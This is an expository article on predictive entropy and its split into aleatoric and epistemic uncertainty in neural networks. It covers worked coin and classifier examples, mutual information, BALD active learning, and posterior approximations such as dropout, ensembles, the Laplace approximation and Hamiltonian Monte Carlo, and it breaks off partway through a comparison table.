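# Predictive entropy and epistemic uncertainty in deep neural networks

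## Hypotheses, predictions and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. In deep learning, the model is a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A common method averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data plausibly well, then takes the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the average spreads its probability over the possible answers. The method then divides that entropy into a part that researchers attribute to noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and a part they attribute to missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

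Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is of little use to someone who has to accept a prediction immediately, whatever its quality. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the distinction becomes useful when the user can collect more data or decline to decide. For example, more training scans may well help if a medical scan comes from a kind of machine that was absent from the training data, but they will not sharpen a blurred scan.

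### What a classifier outputs

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible label y. The network computes one raw score per label. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities always add up to 1, and an ordinary softmax output has no entry for "unlike anything in the training data".

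Developers usually train such a network by adjusting its weights to lower the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a fox. When similar inputs have different labels, the average log loss is lowest if the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. If annotators read a smudged digit as a 1 half of the time and as a 7 the other half, the network gets the lowest average loss by giving each label a probability of one half.

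The same network may also output one half for each when the input is a letter from an alphabet it never met in training, because the two scores happen to be equal. The two numbers do not distinguish these cases. Unfamiliar or difficult inputs also do not reliably produce low-confidence outputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, warn that a classifier's normalised scores do not necessarily capture uncertainty about the model itself. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as an uncertain best guess from little data, but the probability alone does not show how much evidence supports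 it.

### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

One way to keep track of the evidence is to consider several candidate rules for predicting labels from inputs. Each rule is called a *hypothesis*, h. For a network, a hypothesis is either a setting of the weights or the function that those weights compute. These two definitions are not equivalent, because different weight settings sometimes compute exactly the same function, as Wimmer (2025) notes in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

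The *prior*, p(h), is the probability of a hypothesis before any data arrive. The *likelihood*, p(D | h), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data:

p(h | D) = p(h) × p(D | h) / p(D)

Here p(D) is the sum of p(h) × p(D | h) over all hypotheses, which makes the posterior add up to 1.

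A coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the two hypotheses have equal prior probability. Four tosses give heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (heads 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.379 |
| Bent (heads 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 | 0.0512 | 0.621 |

To predict the next toss, an observer averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability: 0.379 × 0.5 + 0.621 × 0.8 = 0.686. This average is the *posterior predictive distribution*. If the tosses continue in the same proportion, to 15 heads in 20, the posterior probability of the bent coin rises to 0.922. Hüllermeier and Waegeman interpret such a change as a gain in knowledge, since the learner becomes less uncertain as the posterior concentrates on a few hypotheses.

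The same rule applies to networks on a larger scale, with each weight setting as a hypothesis. If we treat the training examples as independent, the likelihood of a weight setting is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct training labels. The log loss summed over the training set is the negative logarithm of this likelihood, so training on log loss alone searches for the one weight setting with the highest likelihood and discards the rest. Keeping the rest means averaging over all possible weight settings, an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size.

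### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The entropy of a probability distribution p over labels is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over the labels. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. The bent coin has −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500 nats, and a coin with two heads has none.

Entropy as a measure of uncertainty follows from the log loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action according to their own beliefs. Under log loss, the best action is to report those beliefs, and the expected loss is their entropy. Under squared error, the expected loss is the variance. Both expectations use the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong,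 so low entropy does not guarantee low error.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average extra log loss from predicting q when the labels follow p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Compared with predicting the true probability, predicting 80% adds 0.75 log(0.75/0.8) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.2) = 0.007 nats per toss to the expected log loss, and predicting 50% adds 0.131 nats. The difference between these two values produced the earlier change in the posterior. Over 20 tosses with 15 heads, it adds up to 2.47 nats, and e to the power 2.47 is about 11.8, the ratio of 0.922 to 0.078.

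### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use coins to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One observer holds a coin known to be fair. Another knows nothing about their coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Both give heads a probability of one half, so both predictions have an entropy of 0.693 nats. After ten heads in a row, the first observer still gives heads a probability of one half, while the second, using Bayes' rule, gives it 11/12.

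The first observer's uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome and remains even when everything about the coin is known. The second observer also faces *epistemic* uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the true probabilities. Most practical cases involve both kinds. Even someone who learned the unknown coin's exact bias usually could not predict the next toss. Uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is purely epistemic. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, and checking a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

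The posterior predictive distribution averages over the hypotheses, so it does not show the difference between the two observers. Recovering that difference requires checking whether the individual hypotheses agree on an uncertain prediction or disagree with one another. Comparing the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the individual predictions does this.

What counts as chance also depends on the information the model uses. In Wimmer's example, a model that uses only the frequencies of a die's past rolls has to treat the next roll as random, but a model that also receives the die's starting position and spin can predict some of what looked like chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The extra feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty and tends to raise the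 epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split of predictive entropy "a modeling convention" in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

### Where the distinction came from

*Aleatory* comes from the Latin *alea*, a die or game of dice, and *epistemic* from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge. Structural reliability engineers used the two terms before they became common in deep learning. Writing for that field in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They held that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote this passage with approval.

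Bayesian work on neural networks predates the popularity of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in machine learning. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, a companion paper from the same year, argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior instead of relying on the most probable weights, and found that averaging improved performance. It also derived an information-theoretic rule for choosing which data to collect next. Bickford Smith and colleagues place this work among the sources of today's entropy formulas. They date the popularity of the two terms to papers by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017.

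Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and tested this by training networks to estimate the distance of each pixel in a photograph, using a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D dataset. The variance they labelled epistemic fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on indoor scenes from another dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed. The results of their second task, assigning each pixel to a class of object, were less consistent with this distinction. A network trained on road scenes showed more than twice as much aleatoric uncertainty on the indoor scenes as on roads (0.264 against 0.111), although they concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

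"Reducible with more data" nevertheless became the usual definition. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls Kendall and Gal's phrase the field's most-cited definition and disputes it with a case in which no amount of further training data helps. The phrase is also narrower than the engineers' version, which allowed for refining the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this too, by counting two gaps as epistemic. The first is between the learned hypothesis and the best available one, and more data should close it. The second is between the best available hypothesis and the truth, and more data cannot close it unless the set of hypotheses changes. They add that most methods assume the second gap does not exist.

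### Epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic term and the epistemic estimate

Authors often use "epistemic uncertainty" for three different things, and the coin from the table shows how much they can differ. Suppose again that its true chance of heads is 75%, which neither hypothesis allows for.

*Epistemic uncertainty*, in the sense used here, is the observer's lack of knowledge about the true label distribution, in this case about the 75%. Nobody can measure it directly in a real application. Wimmer observes that one can check whether a prediction came true, but not whether 98% was the right amount of confidence.

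The *epistemic term* is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution minus the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions. After the four tosses it is 0.622 − 0.573 = 0.049 nats. It equals the mutual information between label and hypothesis, which is how much information the next toss is expected to give about which hypothesis holds. The figure is exact, but only for these two hypotheses and this prior. If 75% of tosses keep landing heads, the posterior concentrates on the bent coin and the term goes to zero, while the predicted chance of heads approaches 80%. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that with finite data the term only estimates how far the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate.

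The *epistemic estimate* is the value computed from a finite set of trained or sampled networks. If an observer draws three hypotheses at random from the coin's posterior, there is a 29% chance that all three are the same, and the estimate is then zero even though the epistemic term is 0.049. A larger sample would correct this error. But separately trained neural networks are generally not draws from the exact posterior, and Young argues that their disagreement can reflect the training procedure more than the epistemic term.

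## Predictive entropy and its two terms

The coin's epistemic term of 0.049 nats came from subtracting one entropy from another. The same subtraction works for any posterior, including one over the weights of a neural network. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived it for networks with a probability distribution over their weights in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Smith and Gal (2018) applied it to image classifiers in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. The subtraction remains in common use. For example, the software package that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe in *probly* computes entropy-based scores and, where possible, splits them into total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

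### From the average prediction to mutual information

Consider a single input x. Hypothesis h gives label y the probability p_h(y), and the posterior gives the hypothesis the weight p(h | D). The calculation starts by averaging the predictions:

p̄(y) = Σ_h p(h | D) × p_h(y)

The entropy of this posterior predictive distribution is the *total uncertainty*, or predictive entropy:

total = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y)

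The *aleatoric term* uses the same two operations in the opposite order. It takes the entropy of each hypothesis's prediction first, and averages afterwards:

aleatoric = −Σ_h p(h | D) Σ_y p_h(y) log p_h(y)

The *epistemic term* is the total minus the aleatoric term. To see what this difference measures, replace the first p̄(y) in the formula for the total with its definition:

total = −Σ_h p(h | D) Σ_y p_h(y) log p̄(y)

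The two expressions now differ only inside the logarithm, so subtracting them gives

epistemic = Σ_h p(h | D) Σ_y p_h(y) log [p_h(y) / p̄(y)] = Σ_h p(h | D) × KL(p_h ‖ p̄)

The epistemic term is therefore the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of each hypothesis's prediction from the average prediction. It is never negative, because a divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if every hypothesis with any posterior weight makes the same prediction for this input.

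It is also the mutual information between label and hypothesis. Mutual information measures how far two quantities are from being independent. It is the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions. The joint probability of hypothesis h and label y is p(h | D) × p_h(y). If the two were independent, it would be p(h | D) × p̄(y). Dividing the first expression by the second gives p_h(y) / p̄(y), the ratio inside the logarithm above.

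The result can also be interpreted in terms of log loss. Suppose one of the hypotheses is true, with probabilities given by the posterior. A forecaster who knew which one would report its prediction and expect a log loss equal to the aleatoric term. Without that knowledge, the forecaster would do best to report the average prediction, and the expected log loss would equal the total. The epistemic term is the difference, which is the expected additional loss from not knowing the true hypothesis. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) identifies this term as the variance in a bias-variance decomposition of the expected log loss, where the bias is the additional loss from reporting something other than the average.

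None of these formulas contains the true label distribution, so the epistemic term correctly measures the loss due to ignorance only if the posterior reasonably describes what might be true.

To compute the epistemic estimate from M networks, researchers usually give each a weight of 1/M. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on efficient model evaluation, shows that with equal weights the estimate equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. The estimate cannot exceed log M, because learning which of M equally probable networks is correct provides at most log M nats of information. It is therefore at most 0.693 nats for two networks and 1.609 nats for five, even with a thousand possible labels.

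### Three pairs of networks

Two equally weighted networks classify an input as A or B. The table shows three pairs of predictions, with uncertainties in nats.

| Probabilities of A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both networks give A a probability of one half, the calculation attributes all the uncertainty to noise, which is correct for the smudged digit but not for the letter from an unknown alphabet.

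If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again one half, so the total is unchanged. But each network's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.056 nats. The remaining 0.637 nats come from the networks' disagreement. The divergence formula gives the same value, since for either network KL(p_h ‖ p̄) is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.637.

When both networks give A a probability of 0.99, all three numbers are low. Each network's log loss is 0.010 if the label is A and 4.605 if it is B, but the entries in the table are the same in either case. An epistemic term of zero means that the hypotheses agree. They may agree because the data have ruled out the alternatives or because they all share the same mistake. The central problem with treating a low epistemic term as evidence of knowledge is that the decomposition alone cannot distinguish between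 these two explanations.

Smith and Gal point out that the mutual information, which is the epistemic term, cannot exceed the predictive entropy, because the aleatoric term cannot be negative. When the average prediction is 0.99 to 0.01, the mutual information is at most 0.056, however many networks are averaged. Smith and Gal discuss this limit in connection with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network choose the wrong class. An attacker who raises the probability of the wrong class towards 1 also lowers the predictive entropy, and therefore the upper limit on the mutual information. They also mention meaningless images, far from any training data, that networks classify with confidence.

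### What a label would reveal about the hypothesis

Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic term can also start from the hypothesis instead of the label:

epistemic = H(h | D) − E_y[H(h | D, x, y)]

Here H(h | D) is the entropy of the current posterior over hypotheses, and the second term is the posterior's expected entropy after the label of x is observed. The difference is the expected information that the label would give about the hypothesis.

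Each of the two networks that disagree has a probability of one half before the label is known, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. If the label is A, Bayes' rule raises the first network's probability to 0.99 and lowers the second's to 0.01, which leaves an entropy of 0.056 nats. If the label is B, the two probabilities are swapped and the entropy is the same. The expected reduction is therefore 0.637 nats, as before.

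Observing a particular label can also increase the uncertainty about the hypothesis. After the four coin tosses in the earlier example, the entropy of the posterior over "fair" and "bent" was 0.664 nats. Another head would reduce it to 0.589, but a tail would raise it to 0.671, because a tail is evidence against the hypothesis that was more probable. The average reduction, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.049 nats.

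If both networks give A a probability of 0.99, no label for this input can change the posterior. A label of B multiplies each network's weight by 0.01, and normalisation returns both weights to one half. Even a hundred B labels in a row would leave the weights unchanged. The labels would show that the predictions are poor, but the posterior reflects only the relative support for the hypotheses it contains, and the labels would not favour one network over the other.

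The symmetric form is useful in active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. The learner can choose the input whose label should reveal most about the model, an idea that *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) traces to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. Applying this idea directly requires computing the entropy of a distribution over all the model's parameters, which is usually impossible. It also requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate input. With ten possible classes, choosing one of 10,000 unlabelled images would take 100,000 posterior updates.

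Houlsby and colleagues avoided both difficulties by returning to entropies over labels. Their rule, *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement* (BALD), is to request the label of the input with the highest value of

H(y | x, D) − E_h[H(y | x, h)]

This quantity is the epistemic term, total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. Computing it requires only the current posterior and entropies over a small number of labels. The rule selects inputs where the individual hypotheses make confident predictions but the average prediction is uncertain. It is greedy and picks only the best single next label, because finding the best set in advance is computationally intractable in general.

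An older alternative is to request labels where total uncertainty is highest. This does not distinguish two networks that both give 0.5 from two that give 0.99 and 0.01, since both pairs have a total uncertainty of 0.693. Houlsby and colleagues explain that in classification this rule can keep selecting inputs with noisy labels, where another label teaches the model little. BALD gives these inputs a low score if the hypotheses agree about the noise. But it also gives a score of zero to an input that every hypothesis misclassifies in the same way, so it provides no reason to request the label that would expose the error.

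### Variance and predictions with several peaks

In regression the answer is a number, such as a distance or a temperature, and researchers often measure uncertainty by variance. The law of total variance provides a similar decomposition:

Var(y) = E_h[Var(y | h)] + Var_h(E[y | h])

The first term on the right is the variance of each hypothesis's prediction, averaged over the hypotheses, and counts as aleatoric. The second is the variance of their mean predictions, and counts as epistemic. Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a car. One predicts 10 metres and the other 14, each with a variance of 1 square metre. The aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. Kendall and Gal measured these two kinds of variance on photographs. Variances are in squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root when the result has to be on the same scale as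 the prediction.

The variance version is easy to compute, but its epistemic part depends only on the means. Suppose two networks predict how far a car will move sideways to pass an obstacle. One gives a probability of one half each to 1 metre left and 1 metre right. The other gives a probability of three quarters to no movement and one eighth each to 2 metres left and 2 metres right. Both predictions have a variance of 1 square metre and a mean of zero, and because the means are equal, the epistemic variance is zero. Yet no outcome is possible under both networks, so a single observation would show which is correct, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two hypotheses.

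Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) make this objection to variance in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*. The same problem arises in physical systems with two stable states, where two models can predict the same average position for a particle but differ on which state it will end up in. Mutual information reflects this difference because it depends on the full shape of each predicted distribution.

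For continuous answers, entropy depends on the unit of measurement. Changing metres to centimetres adds log 100 to both the total and the aleatoric term, but leaves their difference, the mutual information, unchanged. Either term can also be negative. The mutual information is harder to compute than for class labels, because even a mixture of a few bell curves has no exact formula for its entropy. Guilhoto and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on it for networks that output such mixtures.

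Depeweg and colleagues demonstrated the entropy version on an artificial regression problem. They generated 750 points with noise that varied with the input. The points were clustered around three input values, with few in between. The estimated epistemic term was highest where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not reveal these regions because it also included the noise.

### Which class the networks disagree about

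A single number for the epistemic term does not show which labels the networks disagree about. This can matter a great deal in medicine. In the following example, which uses illustrative numbers, two networks grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and a patient with moderate or severe damage needs treatment.

| | Healthy | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, first network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
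| Patient 1, second network | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patient 2, first network | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Patient 2, second network | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Both patients have the same total, aleatoric and epistemic terms, with an epistemic term of 0.0227 nats, because entropy does not depend on what the labels mean. For the first patient, the networks disagree about whether the eye is healthy or mildly damaged, and neither condition needs treatment. For the second, they disagree about whether the eye is healthy or severely damaged, so a doctor with time to review only one photograph should choose the second.

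Toure and Stephens (2026) propose a way to recover this information in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They give each class k a score,

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

where μ_k is the average probability that the networks give to class k, and Var(p_k) is the variance of that probability across the networks. The score comes from approximating each network's entropy by a quadratic around the average prediction. The linear part disappears when averaged over the networks. The quadratic part depends on the curvature of the entropy, which is −1/μ_k for class k and has no terms that mix classes. The aleatoric term is therefore approximately the total minus the sum of the scores, which means that the scores add up to approximately the epistemic term.

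For the first patient, the scores are 0.0100 for "healthy", 0.0125 for "mild", and zero for the other two classes. The second patient's scores are the same, except that the 0.0125 is for "severe" instead of "mild". In both cases the sum is 0.0225, close to the exact value of 0.0227.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) derives a sum of the same form as the limit of the mutual information when there are many training examples. In that limit the variances are inversely proportional to the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves the epistemic term. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the data can identify a single correct parameter setting. The second assumption generally fails for neural networks.

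Dividing by the average probability matters most for rare classes. If the networks give a class an average probability of 0.01, its variance cannot exceed 0.0099, however strongly they disagree. Raw variance therefore tends to hide disagreement about a rare but dangerous condition. But the division can also overstate a class's contribution. If one network in a hundred gives a class probability 1 and the others give it 0, C_k is 0.495, while the class's exact contribution to the mutual information is only 0.046. In such cases the score works better as a warning about the class than as a measure of its share of the epistemic term.

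Toure and Stephens provide a check for this, based on how lopsided the distribution of p_k is across the networks. It would flag the one-in-a-hundred case but not the two networks that give 0.99 and 0.01, because their disagreement is perfectly symmetric, even though their scores add up to 0.480 instead of 0.637. The approximation generally worked well on their retinal images, where the sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.988 with the exact estimate. But only 63% of the images with severe damage passed the check, compared with more than 94% of those with no or mild damage, so the approximation was least reliable for the grade where a mistake is most serious.

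The experiment used 39,970 photographs, divided into training, validation and test sets, and 30 samples from an approximate posterior. The average epistemic estimate was 0.024 nats for severe cases that the model graded as healthy and 0.027 for severe cases that it graded as moderate. Only the first error leaves a patient untreated, but the estimates are almost the same. The class scores differed between the two errors, with disagreement centred on "moderate" for the first and a raised score for "healthy" for the second.

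Toure and Stephens then ranked the test images by the higher of the two scores for moderate and severe damage, and passed the most uncertain fifth to a human. Among the remaining patients who needed treatment, the model missed 30.2%, compared with 33.9% when they ranked the images by mutual information. Averaged over all shares of images passed to a human, the miss rates were 28.5% and 43.6%, respectively. When they used an approximation to the posterior that takes less compute, randomly switching off parts of a single network, the averages were 41.9% and 42.5%, so the advantage almost disappeared. They concluded that the way a model approximates its posterior affects the result at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure.

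## How deep learning approximates the posterior

For the two coins, applying Bayes' rule took two multiplications and a division. For a neural network, the denominator p(D) is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible weight setting. Approximating this integral with a grid of 100 values per weight takes 10,000 passes over the training data for a network with two weights. For a network with a million weights, it would take 100 to the power of a million passes.

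Guessing weights at random does not help, because almost all settings fit the data badly, and the ones that fit well are scattered. Wimmer notes that reordering the neurons within a layer leaves a network's function unchanged, so a network with three hidden layers of five neurons has at least 120³ = 1,728,000 equivalent versions of a typical solution. These versions make identical predictions, so an approximation can safely miss most of them. Other solutions fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs, and an approximation that misses those will understate the epistemic term.

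### The common recipe

In practice, researchers replace the integral with a finite sample of networks. For an input x, the procedure is:

1. Draw N networks from an approximate posterior.
2. Run x through each network to obtain N probability distributions over the labels.
3. Average the N distributions.
4. Compute the entropy of the average, which estimates the total uncertainty.
5. Compute the entropy of each distribution and average the results, which estimates the aleatoric term.
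6. Subtract the second number from the first to obtain the epistemic estimate.

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the same one of two labels. The average probability is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The networks' individual entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611 nats, with a mean of 0.536. Subtracting this from 0.673 gives an epistemic estimate of 0.137 nats. With few networks, the estimate tends to be too low.

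Steps 2 to 6 are the same for every sampling method. The methods differ in how they obtain the networks, which affects what disagreement among the networks means.

### Approximations around one trained network

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps dropout on when the trained network makes predictions. Each pass of the same input switches off a different set of units, so the prediction changes slightly. Each pass counts as one sampled network. The method needs only one training run, plus N passes per input to sample N networks.

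Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units while keeping the underlying weights fixed, so all the sampled networks are variations on one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate also affects both how strongly training regularizes the network and how much its predictions vary afterwards. A fixed rate of 10% switches off about a tenth of the units whether the network was trained on a thousand examples or a million, so the spread of predictions shrinks with more data only if the learned weights change in a way that reduces it.

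The evidence on dropout is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) cites a study of soil measurements in which dropout gave wider and more reliable intervals on unfamiliar data than resampling the training set did. The paper also tests dropout in two network designs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small clothing images. The more accurate design was markedly overconfident, and the other was better calibrated.

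*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual choice gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others. Training then has to learn a mean and a width for every weight, which doubles the number of learned parameters. It maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound, which has two equivalent forms:

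E_q[log p(D | h)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not contain p(D), so a computer can estimate it. On the right, log p(D) does not depend on q, so raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior.

Treating weights as independent can make the spread of predictions too narrow or too wide. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is a bell curve in which each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19. If the prediction depends on the sum of the weights, its variance falls from 3.8 to 0.38. If it depends on their difference, its variance rises from 0.2 to 0.38. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, warn that the uncertainty from common approximations may not even qualitatively resemble what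 the Bayesian model implies. An approximation with a single bell curve per weight also usually covers only one of the possible solutions.

The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, using the curvature of the loss there, including the prior's contribution. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) writes a sample as the trained weights plus random noise whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The noise is therefore larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

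The Laplace approximation can describe a posterior well near its peak but less well elsewhere. For example, if a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, and every probability of heads was equally likely beforehand, the posterior peaks at 0.8. The curvature there is 62.5, so the approximation is a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.126. The exact posterior has a similar standard deviation, 0.120, but its mean is 0.75. The bell curve also puts about 6% of its probability on values above 1, which are impossible.

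The Laplace approximation requires no retraining, but it uses the Hessian of the loss, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Developers therefore simplify the Hessian or apply the method only to the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks with the same architecture and training data. Each starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different order. This randomness comes from the training procedure, and no step samples from a posterior. The ensemble averages the networks' predictions equally and represents each solution by a single setting of the weights, so it leaves out the other plausible weights near that setting.

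The separate training runs in an ensemble tend to reach different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strong record of ensembles to this, but add that the advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) examined networks that predict missing entries in a table from its other rows. Ensembles beat their average member at every model size, and with 1,000 rows an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size. Sampling around one solution with a variational method improved on its central network by only 0.2% to 2.5%, with little gain after about eight samples.

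Training, storing and running an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute and memory as one network. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls it unrealistic to hold more than a few copies of a network with billions of weights in memory. Many variants that need less compute or memory share most of their weights between members, but this also makes the members more alike.

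### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing p(D) by comparing hypotheses two at a time, using a ratio in which p(D) cancels. In the coin example, the likelihoods after four tosses are 0.0625 for "fair" and 0.1024 for "bent", and the priors are equal. At each step, the chain proposes switching to the other hypothesis. It always accepts a move from "fair" to "bent", and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.0625/0.1024 = 0.61. Over a long run, it spends 62.1% of its time at "bent", which is the exact posterior probability.

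With millions of weights, random proposals almost always land on poor networks. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) uses the slope of the posterior to make better proposals. It treats the weight setting as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over many small steps, and accepts or rejects the final position depending on how much the simulation changed the total energy. An infinitely long chain would sample the posterior exactly. But each step requires a pass over the whole training set, and no test can prove that a finite chain has run long enough.

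Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate the slope from a small batch of examples instead. The simplest version changes the weights w at each step by

new w = w − αg + √(2αT) × ε

where α is the step size, g is the estimated gradient of the negative log posterior, ε is random noise from a standard bell curve, and T is a "temperature", equal to 1 for the ordinary posterior. Without the noise term, this would be ordinary training. These samplers usually omit the accept-or-reject step, so both the batches and the finite step size bias the result.

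Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used cyclical stochastic-gradient MCMC to classify the emotions in Reddit comments. They sampled weights for only the last layer of a language model and kept the rest fixed. In each cycle, the step size started large, so that the sampler could move between solutions, and then shrank. They added noise and collected samples only in the last quarter of each cycle. They ran eight cycles of 2,500 steps and discarded the first two cycles, which left 30 sets of weights.

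Inoshita and Ueno ranked 23 of the 28 emotions by average aleatoric term and by how often human annotators disagreed. The two rankings correlated at 0.489 for the sampler, 0.290 for a five-member ensemble and 0.250 for dropout. But the sampler had a higher calibration error against the annotators' majority label, at 0.193 compared with 0.107 for the ensemble and 0.104 for dropout. The researchers attribute the higher error to the calibration measure, which penalises predictions for reflecting genuine disagreement.

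### What long-run sampling showed

Until 2021, nobody had compared these approximations with a carefully sampled posterior for a modern network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports running HMC on 512 specialised processors. The main image experiment used a 20-layer network and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The full run, which kept 720 samples from three chains, took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training set.

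The table compares each method's average prediction with that of HMC. "Total variation" is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, averaged over the test images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
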